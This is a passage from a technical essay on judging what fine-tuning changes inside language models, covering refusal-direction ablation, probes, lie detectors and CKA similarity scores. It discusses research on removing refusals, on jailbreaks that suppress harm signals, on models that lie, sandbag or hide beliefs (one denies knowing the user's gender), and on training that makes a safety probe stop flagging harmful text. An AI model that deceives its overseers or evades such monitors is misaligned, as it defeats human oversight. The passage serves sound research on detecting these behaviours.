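| Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained only | 0.69 | 75% |

The technique used to make the models with refusals removed builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which found that ablating one direction largely disabled refusals in chat models, while adding it made them refuse harmless requests. The edited Gemma complied with every harmful request but kept nearly all of its separation between safe and unsafe prompts. DarkIdol also kept its separation, and looking at other layers did not reveal either model as unsafe.

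Low separation was more informative than high separation, as in the earlier Bayesian example. All six models that scored below 3.5 complied with at least 75% of the harmful requests, while compliance among the eight with higher scores ranged from 5% to 100%. Across all 14 models, the correlation between separation and compliance was −0.55.

These measurements are imprecise because each uses only 16 pairs. The 95% intervals had a median width of 3.4 standard deviations, so the edited Gemma may have lost more separation than the table suggests. In a comparison at a single layer, the edited model scored 4.01 and the original scored 4.70. The direction between the two groups had also rotated, with an average cosine of 0.84 to the original direction, a change the separation score doesn't measure. In DarkIdol, Messenger found that both the separation and the direction were preserved.

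Ordinary fine-tuning can cause a similar split. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models, which screen prompts for other AI systems, on 2,000 harmless examples. The refusal rate of one of them, WildGuard, fell from 35% to 5% on 20 harmful prompts, but the separation between its safe and unsafe clusters, measured as the distance between their means divided by their spread, rose slightly from 0.97 to 1.01. They suggest that fine-tuning damaged how the model used the representation to reach a decision.

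The geometry did reflect the failure in Granite Guardian, another of the three. Its refusal rate fell from 85% to 0%, and the distance between its harmful and harmless means fell to 0.00. But the model produced incoherent text instead of refusing or complying, so it may have broken down more generally rather than losing only its ability to recognize harm.

### Harmfulness and refusal are different signals

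One explanation for these results is that recognizing harm and deciding to refuse are separate processes inside the model. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence for this. It compares activations at the end of the user's instruction with activations at the end of the whole prompt, which comes a few tokens later because chat software adds tokens to mark the end of the user's turn.

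Ordinary prompts can't distinguish harmfulness from refusal, since the model refuses most harmful instructions and accepts most harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore collected the exceptions and checked which of the ordinary clusters they fell closer to:

| Type of instruction | At the end of the instruction | At the end of the whole prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model accepted it | Closer to refused harmful instructions | Closer to accepted harmless instructions |
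| Harmless, but the model refused it | Closer to accepted harmless instructions | Closer to refused harmful instructions |

The clusters matched whether the request was harmful when measured at the end of the instruction, but whether the model was about to answer or refuse when measured at the end of the prompt. Researchers often measure only the last prompt token, so the clusters they label "safe" and "unsafe" may instead reflect whether the model will answer or refuse.

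The clusters alone do not prove this, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. A model might accept a harmful instruction because it misjudged the instruction as harmless, and the clusters at the end of the prompt could then still represent harmfulness. They therefore extracted a harmfulness direction from the end of the instruction and a refusal direction from the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two was around 0.1, so they were nearly perpendicular. Yet adding either one could make the model refuse harmless requests, so a simple steering test could not distinguish them.

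They needed a task in which recognizing harm would not lead to a refusal. After each instruction, they added a question asking whether the instruction could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For harmless instructions, adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is much stronger evidence than the clusters because the two interpretations predicted different replies.

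Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found that the harmfulness signal barely changed. The edited Gemma might have kept its clusters for the same reason, if Messenger's score mainly tracked harmfulness. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for Llama-3-8B after fine-tuning on harmless data. The model complied with more harmful requests, but its activations still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. Part of that separation may come from wording, because the harmful and harmless prompts used to extract the harmfulness direction came from different datasets.

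Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal and leave the harmfulness signal strong, but *HARC* (2026) describes attacks that suppress both signals before the model begins to answer.

If a team claims its training taught a model to recognize harm, how well the clusters support that claim depends heavily on where the team measures them. Training that taught only refusals could also widen the separation between clusters at the end of the prompt. Wider separation at the end of the instruction would be better evidence, but the team would still need to show that the model's refusals depend on it.

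### Controls for a clustering claim

The most basic control is to run the same prompts through the model from immediately before the fine-tuning under study. An earlier pretrained model is a poor substitute, as the Llama comparison shows. Fine-tuning a second copy on only harmless examples would also help, by showing how much the clusters move under any further training. The team should report a measure that does not grow with the overall size of the activations, since τ can rise simply because the activations are larger.

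The team can make the clusters less likely to reflect the model's answer by measuring representations at the end of the instruction, before the tokens that close the user's turn. Some risk remains because a model may begin to form its answer early. The team can also check harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. If the accepted harmful requests cluster with the safe prompts and the refused harmless ones with the unsafe prompts, the clusters probably reflect the model's answer.

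Swapping one word in a prompt isn't enough to control for wording. In Messenger's pair, "explosive device" appears only in the harmful prompt, so a model that reacted to the names of weapons would pass. The design by Jain and colleagues suggests a better test. "Design a bomb" and "design a cycle" share a task, while "design a bomb" and "provide the history of bombs" share an object. A team can find a direction using pairs that share a task, then test it on pairs that share an object. A direction that only detects the word "bomb" will fail on the second set of pairs.

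Finally, the team should calculate the group means on one set of prompts and the separation on another. Messenger's method used the same prompts for both, which inflates the scores, according to the study. For one Llama model, the reported separation of 8.37 was above its 95% interval of 3.64 to 7.95. The measure τ has the same bias because each prompt contributes to its own group's mean. In the earlier example of pure noise, the average τ would be about 0.32 in one group and −0.32 in the other. That difference is enough to put nearly every prompt closer to its own group's mean than to the other group's, but the pattern would disappear on new prompts.

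## What does a probe's accuracy show?

A probing study trains a classifier on a model's activations and reports how often the classifier is right, whereas a clustering study reports the distance between groups of activations. A high accuracy in a probing study is the classifier's score, but it is easy to mistake for the model's own score on a test.

To build a linear probe, a researcher might collect 500 prompts in which the user is mistaken and 500 in which the user is right, run them through the model, and record the activation h at one layer and token position. The probe computes

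p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where p is the estimated probability that the user is mistaken, w is a direction with one weight for each number in h, and b is an offset. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for the first group and low for the second. The language model itself doesn't change. As in the earlier example of pure noise, a probe with 4,096 weights can separate even randomly labeled prompts, so only its results on new prompts count.

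Accuracy is the share of new prompts that fall on the correct side of a cutoff, normally p = 0.5. A second measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no cutoff. It is the chance that a random prompt from the first group gets a higher score than a random prompt from the second. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and a value near 0 means the probe ranks the prompts backwards.

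A high score shows that the information is present in the activations. Researchers also conclude from it that the model uses the information, but this doesn't follow. For example, a probe could probably detect whether a sum was posed in French or English, even though the language doesn't affect the answer. Later layers read the residual stream through their own weights, and the probe's training doesn't ensure that those weights respond to the direction w. In the sycophancy example, a model that ignores every stated opinion may still represent whether the opinion is correct, so a successful probe is very weak evidence that the model uses the intended mechanism rather than ignoring opinions.

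### Control tasks and selectivity

Even the first conclusion can be weaker than it sounds, because activations carry a lot of information about the words in the prompt, and a flexible probe can learn a task from the words alone. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. They then built a *control task* by giving each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "dog" might be tagged as an adverb wherever it appeared. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can get them right only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag.

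selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

One probe, a neural network with a hidden layer, scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones. It got the random tags right by memorizing them, and memorization could also explain most of its accuracy on the real tags, since most English words nearly always take the same part of speech. Its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is only 4.5 points, so the 97.3% is little evidence that ELMo represents grammar. A linear probe was almost as accurate on the real tags, at 97.2%, but scored only 71.2% on the random ones. Its selectivity of 26.0 points makes memorization a much poorer explanation for its accuracy on the real tags.

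Two layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, which would have raised the probe's accuracy there without showing that the layer represents grammar better.

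*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task gives a word like "love" a single tag, although the word can be a noun or a verb, and so rewards pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that would rank worst of those compared on selectivity, while the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Low selectivity is therefore better treated as a warning than as a measure of how much the model represents.

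In fine-tuning studies, labels usually belong to whole prompts rather than words, and a common control is to shuffle them among the prompts. This detects overfitting but not reliance on surface cues. If every mistaken user in the dataset writes "I'm convinced", shuffling breaks the link between that phrase and the label. The control probe's accuracy falls to chance, so the real probe looks highly selective even though it may detect only the phrase. A closer equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's task would give each template an arbitrary label and test the probe on new prompts from the same templates. If the control scored 92%, the team would know that the probe can recognize templates, and should test it on templates left out of training.

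### Could a simpler classifier do as well?

The most direct way to check whether a probe relies on surface cues is to compare it with a classifier trained only on the text. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets, but a classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases usually exceeded 95%.

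Wang and colleagues then used GPT-4o to make the harmful prompts harmless while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of the new prompts correctly and flagged the rest as harmful. After GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless requests, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, which suggests that the probes had relied heavily on phrasing.

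Their most dramatic result is harder to interpret. A probe on Gemma-3-27B fell from 99.4% accuracy to 0.0% on HarmBench, a dataset it had not seen. HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so the probe must have classified all of them as harmless. It may have learned nothing about harm, or every score may have shifted below the cutoff while harmful prompts still scored higher than harmless ones. AUROC could tell these two failures apart, which accuracy can't do.

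Probes do better than word counts on datasets where individual words are less useful for telling harmful prompts from safe ones. XSTest pairs questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?", so alarming words appear in both safe and harmful prompts. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested probes from four base models on XSTest and found that they beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC. On prompts from two other benchmarks the advantage was between 0.03 and 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that sounded harmful but weren't. The probes therefore detected more than vocabulary, but they were partly detecting whether a prompt sounded harmful.

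Kong and Li (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, used a stricter design, with 49 pairs of prompts that repeat the same evidence word for word but ask different questions about it. In one pair, the evidence is that two groups of schools had similar past trends in sixth-grade math. This supports an assumption behind a study of sixth-grade math but has no bearing on a study of ninth-grade math. Linear probes on three models labeled both prompts correctly in 18 to 21 pairs, and no text-only classifier did so in more than four. This is good evidence that the activations contain information about how the evidence relates to the question, even though the probes failed on more than half of the pairs. Kong and Li add that the result doesn't show the model uses this information when it generates an answer.

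An untrained network is another useful baseline. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's word vectors through a network with random weights and found that a linear probe still tagged 96.3% of words correctly. Using ELMo's trained layers instead improved accuracy by less than one point. For a claim about fine-tuning, the baseline is the model just before fine-tuning, and the result of the comparison depends on whether the researcher reuses the old probe or trains a new one.

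### Old probe or new probe?

Suppose a probe gives one group of prompts an average score of +3 and the other an average of −3, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group and a cutoff at 0. It is 99.9% accurate. Fine-tuning could then change the activations in several ways without removing any information:

- **A small rotation.** If the line between the two groups turns by 30 degrees, the old probe still sees a gap of 6 × cos 30° = 5.2, and its accuracy only falls to 99.5%.
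- **A large rotation.** If the line turns by 90 degrees, the old probe sees no gap and can only guess. A new probe is 99.9% accurate.
- **A shift.** If every activation moves 6 units against the probe's direction, the averages become −3 and −9. The old probe puts almost every prompt in the second group, so its accuracy is 50%, but its AUROC is still close to 1.

Tsatsos measured the first of these by training probes on base models, then applying them unchanged to each developer's chat model and to versions that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples from a stronger reasoning model. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC on XSTest changed by at most 0.027. In the DeepSeek versions, 38 directions for properties unrelated to safety had turned by similar amounts. A team that finds its safety direction has rotated therefore needs to compare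 it with unrelated directions before claiming that training altered safety in particular.

Training can also shift a model's representations. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found such a shift after training that penalized a probe's score. The original probe stopped flagging harmful text, although harmful and harmless text remained separable. A later section covers this special case.

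Reusing the old probe and training a new one answer different questions, so a team should do both:

| New probe on the original model | Same probe applied to the tuned model | New probe on the tuned model | What one can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | The information predates fine-tuning and stayed in roughly the same direction |
| Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | The information survived, but its direction or position changed |
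| Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Fine-tuning made the information easier to read |
| Succeeds | Fails | Fails | The information became harder to read at this layer, and may be gone or in another form |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The probe gives no evidence of the information in either model, which doesn't prove its absence |

Only the third pattern supports a claim that training taught the model to represent something. A team that reports only the accuracy of a new probe on the tuned model can't distinguish that pattern from the first two. Even when the third pattern appears, a probe on a late layer may only be detecting the tuned model's new answers. Probing an earlier layer, or using only prompts that both models answer the same way, would reduce this risk.

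Another option is to keep the old probe but correct for how the activations have changed. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) ran the same inputs through a model at two stages of training and fitted a linear map, plus a constant shift, from one set of activations to the other. The map was fitted without labels, so it couldn't learn the concept afresh, but it restored the old probe's performance in all nine cases tested. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance.

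New probes can also reveal a change that accuracy on one task would hide. For *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on true and false statements about definitions, facts, logic and fiction, then tested them on sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its original answer to match the user's. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 in the 70B chat version and 0.59 in the 8B chat version. A probe trained on sycophantic lies still scored above 0.95 in the 70B chat model, so the information was still there, but sycophantic lies shared a direction with other falsehoods less than before. Ying and colleagues suggest that this may explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but post-training changed much else as well, and the probe results don't show which change mattered.

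### Why lie detectors fail on new lies

The sycophancy result is an example of a wider problem. A detector that works on one kind of lie often fails on another, so it may not be detecting lying at all.

For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study on Anthropic's alignment blog, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected lies from open models in 12 settings, including some where the models feigned weakness at chess and others where they agreed with a user's false belief. They fine-tuned Gemma models on half of the lie types to judge whether they had lied, and tested them on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the trained types but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on the new ones, barely better than simply asking the model. Training transferred between lies that were similar on the surface, so training on one kind of feigned inability helped with another, but training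 on factual lies did not help with role-play.

These detectors were whole fine-tuned models, not probes. Hopkins and colleagues note that activation-based methods may do better, but the evidence so far isn't encouraging. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports that a well-known activation probe performed near chance in many settings on Liars' Bench, Kretschmar and colleagues' 2025 collection of prompted and trained lies.

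Cooney and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute, object that in earlier tests, a model trained to state a falsehood may have come to believe it. The model would then not be lying, and a probe would be correct not to flag the statement. They therefore fine-tuned 13 models whose written reasoning reveals the hidden belief. One model reasons that its user is female and chooses feminine French word endings, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

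Each tuned model had new probes, trained on examples of prompted lying. Their scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers. A probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions scored 0.85 on the original models when they lied on request, but 0.52 on the tuned models. The score of a second probe, which uses the activation where the model answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

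The probes may have done worse because of fine-tuning or because the tuned models told a different kind of lie. To separate these causes, Cooney and colleagues prompted untuned models to keep the gender secret. The first probe also did badly on these models, so its failure can't be attributed to fine-tuning. The second scored 0.85, which makes fine-tuning the likelier cause of its decline. Both probes had an AUROC of 0.75 on the tuned models, so the first probe's near-chance accuracy partly reflects a badly placed cutoff.

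In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight published lie-detection probes on data in which truth and a suspected confound would produce opposite rankings. One test tells the model to put its answer to a sum in square brackets. The true answer appears in round brackets and the false one in square brackets, so only the false answer follows the instruction. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes ranked the false answers as more truthful, with AUROCs from 0.03 to 0.39. The exception got the ranking completely backwards on another test. Most of these probes seem to have learned to detect obedience, which usually accompanies truth in their training data.

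Von Klinski and colleagues addressed this problem with better training data. They trained a linear probe on simple facts, including questions with instructions to give the wrong answer. It scored 1.000 on all three confound tests, as expected, because they designed its training data to pass them. A harder test used answers to factual questions from models playing characters such as a flat-earther, with the true and false answers placed after the same instructions. The new probe scored 0.976, while the "did you lie?" probe scored 0.328. A linear probe can therefore be much less confounded than earlier results suggested, though von Klinski and colleagues expect other confounds remain.

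### When the probe is right and the answer is wrong

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) describe a large gap between what a probe can recover and what a model answers. They asked eight open models questions about cause and effect with prompts that contradict common sense, for example by describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. On 80 such questions, the models answered yes or no correctly only 35% to 53% of the time. A linear probe on the last prompt token recovered the correct answer at least 96.9% of the time in every model.

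Ding and Zhang used several of the controls described above. They trained the probe and chose its layer using only questions where the evidence agreed with common sense, so a probe that had learned to give the common-sense answer would have failed on the reversed questions. Their probe beat a control with shuffled labels by 30 to 36 percentage points. The correct answers were split almost evenly between yes and no. Passing the intermediate activations through the model's own output layer gave only 50% to 58% accuracy, so the probe wasn't simply picking up an answer the model was already about to give.

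Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the label in their main experiment partly matches the format of the question. A probe trained on one phrasing averaged only 67% on the others, which suggests that the direction depends on wording. They built six stricter sets of questions that separate causation from association. In Qwen2.5-14B, the probe and the model's yes-or-no answers were both right on every question in these sets, so the results support the probe but don't reproduce the gap between its accuracy and the model's.

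The model's own answers are better evidence that it can use the information. When Ding and Zhang replaced the yes-or-no question with a choice between two causal directions, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 26% to 99%, so the model could evidently use the information in one format but not the other. Removing the probed direction from the activations also made the model respond almost identically to a question and its reverse, but pushing activations along that direction did not reliably change the yes-or-no answer.

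A gap like this can mislead a fine-tuning study. Suppose a team trains one of these models until its yes-or-no answers are correct, then finds that a probe recovers the right answer 97% of the time. This doesn't show that training taught the model to follow the evidence, because the probe would have been just as accurate before training. Training may only have changed how the model turns that information into a yes or a no.

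### The case for probes

Probes can detect information whether or not the model currently uses it, which makes them useful for checking claims that training removed something. A developer may say that fine-tuning erased a dangerous capability because the model no longer shows it. If a well-controlled probe still detects the relevant information, that claim is wrong.

The probe must not relearn the missing information from its own training examples. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) avoids this in an artificial language from which fine-tuning deletes some rules. It trains the probe only on text that follows the remaining rules, then tests whether the probe can identify a hidden symbol where the text uses a deleted rule. It also tries every layer and keeps the best result, so that it can detect a representation that survives anywhere in the network. Even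 then, a probe's failure is weaker evidence than its success, because a linear probe would miss information in a nonlinear form.

Tsatsos notes that probes need only a few hundred labeled examples and very little computation for each new input, so a team can test every layer and checkpoint of a training run. A probe may be useful for monitoring even if it detects something that merely accompanies lying. Cooney and colleagues consider this use plausible, but they think current detectors are far from supporting high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs.

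## What do similarity scores before and after fine-tuning show?

A similarity score compares the full sets of activations a model produces on the same prompts before and after fine-tuning, giving one number for each layer. Unlike a probe, it needs no labeled examples. Whether high or low, the score doesn't establish how much training changed the model's internal workings, mainly because it gives the most weight to whatever varies most among the activations, which may have little to do with the model's answers.

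### How the scores work

A widely used score is linear centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let X hold the original model's activations and Y the tuned model's, with one row per prompt and one column for each number in the activation. After subtracting each column's average,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F × ‖YᵀY‖_F)

Each entry of the matrix YᵀX measures how strongly an activation in one model varies with an activation in the other, and ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 when both models arrange the prompts in the same pattern, and 0 when no activation in one model correlates with any activation in the other.

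The CKA score stays the same if all of one model's activations are rotated or multiplied by the same number. Adding the same vector to every activation doesn't change it either, because CKA subtracts the averages. Ignoring these changes makes sense for two unrelated networks, where the fifth number in one doesn't correspond to the fifth number in the other. It is less suitable for a model and its fine-tuned copy, because their later layers read particular directions. If a researcher makes a model refuse harmless requests by adding the same vector to every activation at one layer, CKA between the original and altered activations at that layer is exactly 1.

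Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is a close relative. It lists the distance between every pair of prompts in each model, then correlates the two lists. Procrustes distance instead rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining mismatch. If each centered set is scaled so that its squared entries sum to 1, the distance is

d = 2 − 2‖YᵀX‖_*

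where ‖·‖_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. It runs from 0 for a perfect fit to 2 for no overlap. All three are measurements, although some methods, such as self-other overlap, train a model to make its own activations more similar.

### How a score of 0.988 can hide the important change

Suppose a model represents the topic of a prompt with a variance of 9, both before and after fine-tuning. The original model also represents whether the user has stated an opinion, with a variance of 1. Fine-tuning replaces that second feature with one for whether the evidence supports the user, also with a variance of 1. The three features are uncorrelated.

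Per prompt, XᵀX and YᵀY each have 9 and 1 on the diagonal, so both have a norm of √(81 + 1) = √82. YᵀX contains only the shared 9. The score is therefore

CKA = 81 / (√82 × √82) = 81/82 ≈ 0.988

If the small feature decides each model's answer, the two models can disagree whenever the user's opinion conflicts with the evidence, yet still score as almost identical. CKA squares the variances, so a small feature counts for even less. Procrustes distance doesn't square them, and comes to 2 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2, a tenth of its range.

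CKA can also be very low when the feature that decides the answer hasn't changed. If that feature had a variance of 1 and training replaced only the other feature, which has a variance of 9, CKA would be 1/82, or about 0.012.

Chance also raises the score when there are few prompts. For two unrelated sets of noise, with d numbers per activation and n prompts, CKA is about d/(n + d). With 4,096 numbers and 400 prompts, that is 0.91. With the more realistic effective dimension of 400 from the earlier noise example, it is still 0.5. A team can estimate this baseline by shuffling the prompt order of one model's activations and recomputing the score.

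Such corrections can change a conclusion. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) examined whether different models grow more alike as they get larger. After they calibrated the scores, global similarity showed no consistent trend with size, but the similarity of local neighborhoods still showed one.

### Easy features take up most of the variance

The split of 9 to 1 is plausible. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to give two answers about a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy answer was the value of one input, and the hard answer was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned to give both answers perfectly on new lists.

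Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) found in *Representation biases* that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the layer just before the output, while the hard one explained only about 5%. Both features had the same role in that layer, since the network only had to output a yes or no for each. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clear clusters for the easy feature and almost no trace of the hard one.

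Part of the gap comes from the order of learning, since teaching the hard feature first narrowed it but did not close it. Another part arises because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, it can compute whether exactly one of A and B is true by combining "A or B" with "not both", or by combining "A but not B" with "B but not A". Both methods give the same answers but different activations.

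As a result, networks that do the same thing can look different. When Lampinen and colleagues compared networks with RSA, those trained on several hard tasks looked less similar to others trained on the same tasks than to networks trained on easier tasks.

Changes in activations during training can also be misleading. The easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had learned that feature, especially while accuracy on the hard feature was improving fastest. A researcher who compared activations before and after this stage would have seen the easy feature's variance grow most, although the network was mainly learning the hard feature.

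This is a particular problem for claims that a model changed for the right reasons, because whether a user has stated an opinion is probably much easier to compute than whether the evidence supports it. If the same bias holds in a language model, a similarity score will respond more to the rival explanation than to the intended mechanism. Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases in transformers, though in some cases the combination of architecture, task and training method weakened or reversed them.

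### Do the scores track known differences?

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, point out that popular similarity scores give conflicting answers even to basic questions, such as whether two networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations. They propose testing the scores against known differences in function. A good score should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and stay steady under other changes.

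In one test, they deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, an early language model, starting with those with the least variance. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the difference between copies of BERT trained from different random seeds. CKA did not detect the change until 97% of the components were gone. By then, a probe's accuracy at telling positive from negative movie reviews had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Procrustes distance detected it at about 85%, when the probe's accuracy was 70%.

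A third measure, projection-weighted CCA, detected the damage after only 55% of the components were removed, but it was too sensitive to the random seed. It rated the seventh layers of two BERT copies as less similar than it rated the seventh layer and any other layer within one copy. Procrustes distance did consistently well in the study's wider tests, but Ding and colleagues found a set of cases where no score beat chance.

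*RESI* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a later benchmark of 24 similarity scores, found that none was best at everything, though CKA ranked first overall for language models. One of its six tests comes close to measuring whether a model learned the right thing. It uses groups of models trained on data with an artificial cue that gave away the correct label, more reliably for some groups than for others. Under a good score, models from the same group should be more alike than models from different groups. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation, CKA scored 1.00 for an image model but only 0.38 for BERT on movie reviews. No score exceeded 0.64 on that BERT test.

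In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) added a training objective that changed how the neurons of a digit classifier were organized. RSA, CKA and a Procrustes score showed no significant change, but the altered networks differed from the originals in their attribution patterns, which estimate what drives a network's outputs.

### Prompts that make any two models look alike

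The choice of prompts can determine the similarity score. *Dogs aren't Cars* (2026) argues that CKA mixes agreement about which category each input belongs to with agreement about how inputs differ within a category. The activations are X = M + W, where M holds the average for each input's category and W holds the deviations from it. When the categories are far apart, M supplies most of the variance and dominates the score. If every input belongs to one category, M is the same for all of them, so centering removes it, leaving only W.

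In experiments on vision models, the models with the least capacity had the highest CKA to one another. The paper attributes this to a lack of room for anything beyond the categories that every competent classifier learns. When the images were limited to dog breeds, the models differed much more.

*Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction* describes how an entry based on the same idea won a contest to find 1,000 images on which about 141 vision models disagreed most. The entry used only images of dogs and their wild relatives, and it brought the average CKA down to about 0.45. It also chose the images that lowered the score most, so ordinary dog photos would probably give a higher score.

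The same algebra applies to language models. If the prompts mix cooking, law and poetry, the original and tuned models will both separate the topics, and CKA may be high regardless of how training affected the model's treatment of evidence. Prompts on one topic that differ mainly in the quality of the evidence would be a more sensitive test.

A team can also compare prompts that should be affected with prompts that shouldn't. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) uses the ratio

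r = (1 − CKA on harmful prompts) / (1 − CKA on harmless prompts)

In a 3-billion-parameter model, the ratio r was between 1.45 and 2.27 in layers 20 to 26, which the paper treats as a sign of safety-specific change. In some early layers r was almost as high, but the paper dismisses those values as noise because CKA there had fallen by less than 0.035.

This control is useful, but the harmful prompts may be less varied than the harmless ones, which came from a general instruction dataset. Less varied prompts tend to lower CKA, as they did with the dogs, even if training affected both sets equally. This difference in variety can't be the whole explanation, since r was below 1 in layers 12 to 16. Computing r after a second fine-tuning run on unrelated data would show how much of the peak comes from the prompts themselves.

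### When activations look almost unchanged

Researchers can also compare features instead of whole activations. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are usually called features, and many of them respond to something recognizable, such as computer code or the wording of a refusal.

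Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned copies of Google's Gemma 3 1B on different tasks. The study then compared activations before and after training with cosine similarity, which, unlike CKA, is sensitive to rotation. An autoencoder trained on the original model translated both sets of activations into features. At layer 22 of 26, the similarities after 2,000 training examples were:

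| Training task | Raw activations | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Math word problems | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |

Chopra concludes that what the model represents changed greatly even though its activations stayed similar. The high raw similarity is indeed weak evidence that little changed. Suppose two activations share a common part of length 5, and each also has a part of length 1 that is at right angles to the common part and to the other activation's separate part. Their cosine is 25/26, or 0.96, even though their separate parts are completely different. A team should therefore also report the typical cosine between activations from different prompts.

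However, the low feature similarity may overstate the change. A feature is active only above a threshold, so a small change in the activations can switch it on or off. The autoencoder may also describe the tuned model's activations less well because it was trained on the original model's. Adding random noise of the same size as the training change would provide a baseline. If noise lowered the feature similarity just as much, the drop would be little evidence of what the model had learned.

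Even a real change in features may be a side effect. Chopra found that every task disturbed some features with no apparent connection to the training.

### Supervised fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

Similarity scores have been more informative in comparisons of training methods. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program checks a model's answers to problems such as math questions, and training reinforces whatever led to correct ones. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that CKA with the starting model stayed high after this kind of training but fell after supervised fine-tuning.

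Comparing nearest neighbors showed more change than CKA did. The researchers found each activation's ten nearest neighbors in both models, then divided the number of shared neighbors by the number that appeared in either list. The average was 0.48 after reinforcement learning, meaning roughly six or seven of the ten neighbors were the same. After supervised fine-tuning it was 0.07, or about one in ten. The two comparisons started from different models, so the training method may not explain all of the gap.

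Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled comparison in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*. They trained the same four models on math or programming, using supervised fine-tuning in one case and reinforcement learning in the other, then measured 15 aspects of behavior that the training was not meant to change. Supervised fine-tuning shifted these by an average of 4.96 percentage points and reinforcement learning by 1.53.

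For seven concepts, they also measured how far apart a model's activations were for examples with and without a behavior, such as sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies:

concept-distance ratio = ‖μ_with − μ_without‖ after training / ‖μ_with − μ_without‖ before training

Supervised fine-tuning reduced several of these distances, while reinforcement learning mostly preserved them. Across the trained models, changes in distance correlated with changes in behavior for all seven concepts. The correlation was +0.81 for refusal, but −0.78 for sycophancy and −0.95 for power-seeking.

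Elcock and colleagues suggest that the negative signs appear because a direction may encode the absence of a behavior, or because the behavioral score runs the other way. The first suggestion doesn't explain a negative sign for a distance, which stays the same if the two groups swap places. The second might, but the bigger problem is that they didn't predict the sign. A sharper representation of sycophancy could help a model either flatter its users or avoid flattering them. If either sign would count as support, a correlation of 0.95 is weaker evidence than it seems.

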